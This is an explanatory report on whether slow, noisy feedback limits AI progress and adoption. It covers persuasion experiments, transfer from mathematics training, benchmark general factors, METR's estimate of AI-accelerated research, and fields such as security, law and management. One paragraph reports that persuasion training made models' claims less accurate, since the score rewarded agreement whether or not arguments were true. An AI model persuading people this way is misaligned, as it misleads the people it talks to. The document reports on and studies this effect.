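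The most serious rival explanation is that progress is easier to measure on checkable tasks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described striking progress on tasks with easily verified answers. Since the start of that year, the best score had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Both tests have answer keys, so their scores can't show that AI improved more slowly at other tasks.

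### Persuasion

Persuasion looks like a counterexample to the prediction that AI improves fastest at tasks with fast feedback. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts. Persuasion depends on understanding people, whom developers can't simulate well, and there is no automatic way to check whether an argument is persuasive.

Researchers can get useful feedback on how well AI models persuade people. One person's change of opinion is a noisy measure, but researchers can run thousands of conversations at once and average the results. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for around ten minutes and then rated their agreement again.

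Feedback from ten-minute conversations would be fast enough for large-scale training. If each of the 5.3 million answers that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero had been such a conversation, its 10,400 updates would have taken at least 72 days, and paying participants $10 an hour would have cost about $9 million. That is much slower than checking arithmetic, but a large company could easily afford it. A forecaster who considered the latency, noise and cost of this feedback would have correctly expected fairly rapid progress in persuasion, even though the task involves people.

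In the 2025 study, however, training for persuasion raised a model's effect on opinions by at most 51%, so even in the best case about two-thirds of the final effect was there beforehand, presumably from pretraining and general instruction. This counts against the claim that rapid progress requires quick feedback on the skill itself.

A change of opinion is also an imperfect measure of good persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, because the score rewarded agreement whether or not the argument was true. A political campaign also cares how people vote months later, which a rating after ten minutes doesn't measure. Neither study tracks successive models over several years, so they are evidence of how skilled AI has become at persuasion, but not of how fast it improved.

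### Predicted and observed pace

The predictions of pace in the table below are based on how quickly training feedback arrives, how noisy it is, how easily it can be verified, how much it costs, and whether developers can repeat the task. They match the observed pace most clearly in fields with answer keys or recorded outcomes. Most of the fields predicted to progress slowly have no good measure of the trend. The two that have one, computer use and professional documents, seem to have improved faster than predicted.

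| Task | Predicted pace | Observed pace | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained programming | Fast | METR's horizon has recently doubled about every four months | Yes |
| Mathematics | Fast | Horizon similar to software in 2025, and hundreds of open problems solved in late 2026 | Yes |
| Science questions with short answers | Fast | From 39% to 92% on GPQA in two years | Yes |
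| Forecasting a few months ahead | Fast, because past outcomes are on record | Professionals' lead over the best bots fell from about 20 points to 0.26 in a year | Yes, though training on past outcomes may not be the cause |
| Visual computer use | Slower | Much shorter horizon than software, but similar growth in 2025 and large gains by May 2026 | No, as regards pace |
| Professional documents | Slower | From 47.6% to over 85% on GDPval in about a year | Apparently not, if the grading was comparable |
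| Inference code at OpenAI | Fast | 25% success in late 2026, with no trend by type of work | Data too weak to say |
| Open-ended science problems | Slower | 25% on FrontierScience-Research in December 2025 | Data too weak to say |
| Designing tests of AI ability | Slower | From clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year | Data too weak to say |
| Grading philosophical arguments | Slower | Below human performance | Data too weak to say |
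| Persuasion in short conversations | Fairly fast | Better than human experts by June 2026 | Data too weak to say |
| Long-range business strategy | Slow | No agreed measure | Data too weak to say |

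## Whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over

AI has improved at computer use and professional documents faster than the quality of feedback on those tasks would suggest. One possible reason is transfer, in which training on some tasks makes a model better at others it did not train on. If a model can learn most of the skills a manager needs by training on mathematics, code and simulated offices, it matters much less that business decisions take years to show results.

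### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes what he sees as the AI companies' main research bet. The companies train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments and expect them to pick up general habits, such as making progress for weeks on a vague problem despite errors. A model that had never run a company could then learn the job by reading six months of the company's documents and conversations, much as a new employee does.

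Patel is unsure whether this will work. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel argues that if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, office exercises are unlikely to teach a model to build a business from scratch. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about the length of a model's input text, which is a narrower problem than the length of a project.

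### Anthropic and Ord

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the strongest claim that skills improve together. It states that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". Three of its findings concern work that is hard to check:

- On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave to its coding agent, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded.
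- Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.
- Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

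The last result shows progress, but it overstates the models' ability because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had done badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that large gaps remain in the models' ability to choose goals.

These figures are better evidence that the skills improve together than that one causes the other. A company can train a model directly on open-ended work using learned judges, and the resulting improvement would not be transfer. All three findings also come from software and AI research, where a program eventually runs or crashes.

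Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview recorded in July, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among the mistakes Toby Ord sees most often. Reasoning models transformed mathematics and coding because they could attempt a problem repeatedly and reinforce what worked. An AI learning to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

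In the 80,000 Hours transcript *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord distinguishes intelligence from capability. He accepts that a system might become extremely intelligent inside a data centre, but says many skills may still require practice in the real world, "especially the things that don't have verifiable rewards". He compares such a system to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but would not be ready to run Apple. Ord allows that thousands of copies working in different firms could learn faster by pooling their experience. He thinks this would help them deal with unusual clients, but not with crises that come once in a decade.

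Ord sees a similar limit within mathematics. A system that could prove any theorem would still need somebody to decide which theorems were interesting. It would also have to invent new theories, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and Ord said in July that AI had not shown it could do this. A proof checker can score a proof but not the value of the question, so the system would have to learn these skills some other way.

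Ord's position therefore allows for a good deal of transfer, which could help a great deal and then level off. Suppose a model setting a price succeeds only if it calculates the costs correctly and predicts how a competitor will respond. If it gets the calculation right 60% of the time and the prediction right 50% of the time, and the two are independent, it succeeds in 30% of cases. Training on mathematics might raise the first figure to 99%, and the success rate to nearly 50%. More of that training would not raise the success rate above 50%, because the model would still get the prediction right only half the time.

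### From mathematics to other tests with answers

Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had not been finetuned. They trained one copy by RLVR on mathematics problems alone, rewarding correct answers. They trained another copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems.

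| Test | Subject | Before training | After RLVR | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
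| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

RLVR on mathematics considerably improved the model's performance in programming and science, but hardly changed it in medicine or instruction following. Planning improved the most, but its starting score was so low that part of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its answers and format them as expected. Training by imitation improved planning by a similar amount but damaged several other skills.

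Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested more than 20 reasoning models released by other groups. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills more often than those trained by imitation. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, and so changes the model less. In the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

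Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on a group of other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. On the four tests that need little reasoning, this ratio was 29% after RLVR. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from a single test, CoQA, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a gain of 182%. A more serious limitation is that all the tests measure accuracy against answers that are already known. The experiment therefore shows transfer only between checkable tasks, as did the earlier finding that Absolute Zero's practice on code improved its mathematics. It doesn't address Ord's doubts, which concern tasks that nobody can check this way.

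### From mathematics to open-ended requests

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to those tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from the same family, on 5,000 requests each. The requests were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and technology) or ordinary conversation. The reward came either from a verifier or from a reward model, which was never given a correct answer.

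They then tested each copy on mathematics, programming and two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For the open-ended requests, a language model compared each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the copy won. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts this share for the length of the answers.

| Training requests | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
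|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The scores allow a rough measure of how much of the possible gain carried over:

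share carried over = (score after training elsewhere − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

For mathematics with a verifier, this ratio is 25.6/56.9 = 45% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.7/52.9 = 71% on Arena-Hard. Training on mathematics alone therefore made the model much better at open-ended requests, though direct training improved it more.

More checkable data did not seem to close the gap. Another group built General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model, training it with a verifier on questions from many subjects. It trained on 46 times as many questions as the model that used 5,000 mathematics problems but scored about the same, with 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. This is the best evidence that transfer levels off, although the two groups used different training methods.

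Direct training may have an unfair advantage in this comparison. The reward model and the judge both reflect general preferences about answers, so training on one could raise a model's scores from the other without making its advice more useful. Yin and colleagues made two checks. When they adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the model trained on conversation still led the one trained on mathematics by 77.0% to 62.8%. When they replaced the original judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead on Arena-Hard shrank from about 15 points to 8. Neither check shows whether the advice would have helped anyone who followed it.

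In the same experiment, skills also transferred in the other direction. Training on conversation, with no known answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as RLVR did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model recognises some correct reasoning. Alternatively, both kinds of training may mainly have brought out what the model had already learned in pretraining, a possibility central to the dispute over whether RLVR creates new ability. The early gains in programming fit this explanation. The model programmed as well after training on only 1,000 conversation requests as it did after 5,000, while its score on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, from 34.8% to 61.2%.

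Training on checkable tasks may carry over less easily to writing than to short answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without a verifier for open-ended writing tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. It proposes training a reward that recognises expert writing, to give models direct feedback on writing rather than rely on practice in mathematics.

### What small models can show about large ones

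Experiments on small open models can isolate the cause of an improvement because the researchers control everything that happens after pretraining. Outsiders can't do this with a leading commercial model, which has trained on code, mathematics, conversation and office work in unknown amounts.

But the small experiments test a much weaker form of training than the one the laboratories are betting on. Each of the main runs by Yin and colleagues used about 61,000 answers, compared with the 5.3 million used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The runs also used only single questions and answers, with no long tasks or extended reasoning. Training on a narrow set of competition problems may teach fewer general skills than training in thousands of environments where a model has to plan, recover from mistakes and ask for information.

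Transfer from mathematics was slightly lower when Yin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a model twice as large. The share carried over was 43% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59% on Arena-Hard. Two small models can't establish a trend, but there is no sign here that the gap closes with size.

The speed-up that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models did not appear on the unusual problems in WeirdML. This is indirect evidence, from larger models, that gains from reinforcement learning do not carry over everywhere, though WeirdML's ban on external tools could explain the result.

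### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. When a single quantity accounts for much of the variation in many tests, statisticians call it a general factor. Epoch AI uses this pattern to build its Capabilities Index. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, each benchmark gives only a narrow picture, and models soon reach its maximum score. The method combines many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. In simplified form, it fits this curve to all the scores at once:

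expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by 1 should score 73%. Each model has only one value of C, so when the curve fits well, a model's results in mathematics help to predict its results in science or programming.

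A general factor can appear without any transfer between skills, though supporters of the laboratories' bet could take this one as evidence that transfer is strong. Suppose a company doubles its training on mathematics every year and separately doubles its training on writing. Its models will improve at both, so the scores will be closely correlated even if practice in mathematics does nothing for writing. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and more training in most subjects, so their scores would rise together anyway.

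The choice of benchmarks is a further problem, because most of them have answer keys or automatic tests. Imagine a collection of 20 tests, of which 19 are checkable and have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. The last one measures business judgement and is unrelated to the rest. The general factor's share of the variation in all 20 tests is then:

(1 + 18 × 0.9) / 20 = 86%

If the judgement test had behaved like the others, the share would have been 90.5%. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure would hardly notice the difference, even though the general factor explains none of the variation in business judgement.

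Anthropic's claim about "the same curve" also depends on how the scores are scaled. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. In Anthropic's data, success on open-ended tasks rose by 50 points in six months, while the preference for Claude's next step rose by 13 points in about five. Without a common scale, nobody can say whether the two skills improved at the same rate. METR's judgement tasks have the same limitation.

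### A test that could settle the question

A company with a leading model could settle much of the dispute by training several copies of the same pretrained model. Some copies would train only on checkable tasks, in amounts that differ by factors of ten. Others would train directly on a field where results come slowly, such as advice to small shops, using the best feedback available. The company would have to keep anything resembling shop advice out of the first group's training.

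The researchers would then assign shops at random to receive advice from different copies and compare their profits a year later. If the laboratories are right, the share carried over should keep rising towards 100% as checkable training grows, but if Ord is right, it should level off well below that. Where direct training isn't practical, the researchers could use experienced human advisers for comparison instead.

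Such a trial would itself have the slow, noisy feedback it is meant to investigate. If 50% of shops reached a profit target with advice from one copy and 55% with advice from another, the researchers would need about 1,560 shops for each copy to detect the difference reliably, the same as the number of patients the clinic needed for each treatment.

A company could get a partial answer within weeks by comparing versions of a model saved just before and just after its training on checkable tasks. Experts could judge each version's business plans, legal strategies and research proposals without knowing which version wrote them. Their preferences would show whether the training had made the work look sounder to experts, but not whether the plans would succeed.

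## Whether slow feedback limits how fast AI can take over a field

A model's business advice, however good, has no effect until people act on it. Shop owners would have to hear about the model, trust it with their prices and change how they run their shops. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that changes like these will spread AI's effects over decades, however quickly the models improve.

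### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The argument has four steps. Some depend on feedback and others on institutions, such as regulators, courts and employers.

| Step | Depends mainly on | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Models use up the knowledge that people have written down | Feedback, which written text supplies at once | Models can practise on new exercises in mathematics and code |
| Further skill in consequential work comes from doing the work | Feedback | Skills may transfer from other training, or simulations may be good enough |
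| A model can do the work only where people adopt it | Institutions | Small trials may provide enough experience |
| People adopt AI slowly where errors are costly | Institutions, and also feedback where safety takes long to prove | Low prices or competition may persuade people to adopt it early |

Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises the starting point as "Learning from the internet is over." A model that few people use then gets little experience to learn from, so it improves slowly and gives people little reason to use it more.

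Self-driving cars are the main example. Like AlphaZero, they improved by repeating a cycle of practice and learning, but this took more than two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much a company could expand its driving from one round to the next.

If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars do no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take nearly 14 years to drive that far, while 10,000 cars would take 50 days. But a regulator who wants the evidence first won't allow 10,000 cars on the road. The delay comes partly from slow feedback, because deaths are rare, and partly from the regulator's caution. Companies can shorten it by counting minor crashes, if those predict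 fatal ones.

Quick tests can also miss faults that appear in real use. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Because of this leakage, the tool's good test results came partly from doctors who had already spotted the problem.

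Other delays have little to do with feedback. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came only when owners redesigned factories around production lines and reorganised the work, because better electric motors alone would not have been enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on AI adoption date from August 2024, before companies could hand hours of programming to an agent. At that time, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The figures also cover all kinds of work, so they are weak evidence about whether serious errors in particular slow adoption.

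In their later article *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a breakthrough, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nor a disappointing model should therefore change anyone's confidence in their view. Evidence against it would have to show people quickly handing over consequential work to AI, with good results.

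### How good human experts are

Doctors, judges and chief executives also learn from slow, noisy results, and each sees far fewer cases than a model can read about. If experience teaches them little, AI might overtake them without much feedback of its own.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them. His predictions kept coming true, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

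In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to predict and that the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

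Simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared the two on questions about health and behaviour, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's future grades. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65.

An equation that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 helps to explain why. In simplified form, it gives the correlation between an expert's predictions and the actual outcomes:

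accuracy = R × G × C

Here R is the correlation that the best formula could achieve with the same information, G measures how closely the expert's own rule matches that formula, and C measures how consistently she applies her rule. (The full equation has another term for useful knowledge that the formula can't capture.) If R is 0.6, G is 0.9 and C is 0.7, the expert's accuracy is 0.38. A formula that applies her rule with perfect consistency would achieve 0.54, and building it requires no data on outcomes. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg found this effect in a study of psychologists' diagnoses, where formulas that imitated the psychologists were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves.

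This is a serious objection to the claim that AI can't surpass people at consequential work until it has done that work. A model that consistently applies what experts already know could outperform many of them without any new feedback. But the history of these formulas supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that formulas predict well, yet experts still make most such predictions themselves. Organisations that do use formulas are slow to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as crime and insurance, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old.

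Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that a low human standard doesn't imply that AI can greatly exceed it. Many outcomes have a high "irreducible error", meaning no forecaster could predict them well with the information available. In Tucker's equation, a perfect forecaster limited to the same information can't do better than R. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The narrow gap between AI and professional forecasters in 2026 is consistent with this prediction so far, but it would be evidence against the prediction if AI became much more accurate than those forecasters.

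Narayanan and Kapoor add that the limit isn't fixed. Better polls make elections easier to predict, and people can use AI to improve their own forecasts. But people's use of AI also makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that relies heavily on AI is no longer a clear human baseline.

A small lead in accuracy can also matter a great deal if it applies to many decisions. Suppose a firm is right 51% of the time on bets that win or lose the same amount. After 10,000 independent bets, it has about a 98% chance of being ahead. After 20, it has a 45% chance of being ahead and a 38% chance of being behind. Irreducible error therefore gives people little protection in a field made up of thousands of small decisions, such as short-term trading, and more in a field where a career contains a few large decisions.

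### Faster AI research

A developer might get around slow feedback by inventing a model that learns more from each result. If each round of feedback took a year, a model that needed ten rounds to learn a skill instead of a thousand would learn it in ten years instead of a thousand. AI could speed up the search for such a model because researchers can test many ideas for it in hours or days, although the best research direction may take much longer to become clear.

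METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside look at whether this is happening. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main result, as quoted in the Indian Express, was that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On that estimate, Anthropic would still have been improving at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI. The causes may also have changed over the year. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic attributed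 the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3*.

Luisa Rodriguez describes two challenges to the estimate on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Others note that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller next to rival companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. In METR's defence, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark trend was just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

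Outsiders can't judge that defence because of the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

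In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In July, METR (2026) had used a simple economic model to estimate how much faster coding could help a researcher. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as before. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and AI gave no help with the rest, the model implies:

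research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5 = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much

The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. Even then, an eightfold gain in the part with fast feedback produces less than a threefold gain overall, because the other work limits the total.

The benchmarks in METR's November estimate are also easy to grade. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's own version. The estimate may therefore describe progress where feedback is fastest. OpenAI's data on real research tasks show that agents still need a lot of help. Benchmarks can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that improvement in Anthropic's mathematics scores had not sped up much, even as AI was solving famous open problems.

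None of these measurements shows how many real outcomes a model needs to learn a new job. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will let AI learn from little data in every setting. They note that language models can already learn some patterns from a few examples in their input, but only for a limited set of tasks.

Better learning methods also can't extract information that the results don't contain. The clinic needed thousands of patients to tell its two treatments apart. A model with enough knowledge of the treatments might need fewer, but each patient's result would still take a year. Faster AI research could therefore reduce the number of rounds a model needs without shortening each round.

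### Pooling the experience of many copies

A surgeon learns mainly from her own few thousand operations, while a model that worked in a thousand hospitals could learn from millions if its copies shared what they learned. Most current models don't change while people use them, but a developer can train the next version on records of their work.

Sharing works best when one company owns all the data. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can record an error in one city and correct the software everywhere. A law firm or hospital is less likely to hand its files to an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that privacy rules limit what organisations can share, especially in healthcare, and that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. A model may learn that a particular manager always says yes in meetings and then changes her mind, but knowing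 this won't help it at another company.

Even with perfect sharing, someone has to link each piece of advice to its result. A hospital may know that a patient recovered without knowing whether the doctor followed the model's suggestion. Copies of one model also tend to give similar advice, so their records may not show what a different choice would have achieved. A developer could make some copies recommend different options at random, as in a clinical trial, but people may object to taking part in the experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor think society won't and shouldn't let developers rapidly expand such experiments.

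Running many copies of a model can reduce noise in the feedback if their results are independent enough. But companies that follow a model's advice in the same year are affected by the same economy, so their results tend to move together. Extra copies also don't shorten the wait for results. A thousand copies can work on a thousand five-year projects at once, but each project still takes five years.

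Learning on the job also creates a new risk. If one copy of an AI draws a wrong conclusion and shares it, every copy may make the same mistake at once. A careful developer would test each change before releasing it, which would bring back some of the delay that learning on the job was meant to remove.

### Software security

Software security has some of the fastest feedback of any valuable work. A model can test for a possible flaw by writing an attack and running it on a copy of the program, which shows within seconds whether the attack works. Much of the world's software is public, so a model can practise on it even if nobody has adopted the model. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On this evidence, AI could take over most of the search for flaws within a few years.

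Repairing software flaws takes longer than finding them. If 5,000 flaws each took two days to confirm and fix, the work would take one engineer about 45 years. AI can speed this up, because tests can show whether a fix stops the attack and whether it breaks anything else. But a fix helps only after people install it, and a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer's approval before updating a scanner.

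Slow institutions hinder defenders more than attackers, because a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust to use a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the defence of old systems well, but it gives little reason to expect attackers to adopt AI slowly.

### Litigation

Lawsuits involve some tasks that are easy to check and others that hardly anyone can check. Sorting legal requests by area of law, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing doesn't, because competent lawyers may disagree about the best strategy. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam takers, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers need many skills it doesn't measure.

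Learning legal strategy from case results would be slow. A case can last for years, and many end in confidential settlements. When a lawyer wins, nobody learns whether another argument would have won more. A model also can't reliably practise against simulated judges and opponents if they react differently from real ones.

Lawyers also learn from slow feedback, and they don't seem to predict outcomes especially well. Before the United States Supreme Court's 2002 term, Theodore Ruger and colleagues built a statistical model that used six general facts about each case. It correctly predicted 75% of the Court's decisions to uphold or overturn a lower court's ruling, while legal experts got 59% right. A model trained on past rulings could probably become a useful forecaster without handling any cases, though that wouldn't make it good at persuading a judge.

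Courts usually require a licensed lawyer to represent a client, and they hold that lawyer responsible for what she files. AI could therefore do most of the reading and drafting while a person still decides the strategy and signs the documents. If that arrangement lasts after models become better at strategy, the profession's rules will be holding AI back, rather than slow feedback.

### Running a company

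A chief executive makes few major decisions, and their results are slow and noisy. That makes the environment wicked in Hogarth's sense, and human managers seem to have learned little from it. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, 2013) studied more than 13,000 stock-market forecasts by financial executives. The executives gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but the return fell within them only 36% of the time. Forecasting the stock market isn't the same as running a company, but the result suggests that senior managers often overestimate what they know.

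AI may not need to be very good at strategy to match such people, though even an excellent model would lose some large bets because some outcomes can't be predicted. It could more easily gain an advantage in smaller decisions. An online shop makes thousands of choices about prices, stock and advertising, and it can test many of them within days. AI could take over these choices long before it decides which companies to buy.

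The law also reserves some decisions for people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be human. But directors can approve whatever a model recommends, so this rule doesn't prevent a company from relying on AI for nearly all its decisions.

Slow feedback could even speed up adoption. If a model's plans look as good as a consultant's and cost far less, a company may start using them years before anyone knows how well they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage poorly controlled AI because it will make too many mistakes. They cite Cruise, a self-driving company that fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. But a car crash is visible within seconds, while a bad strategy may take five years to fail, and the company's owners can then attribute the failure to the economy, a competitor or the previous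 chief executive.
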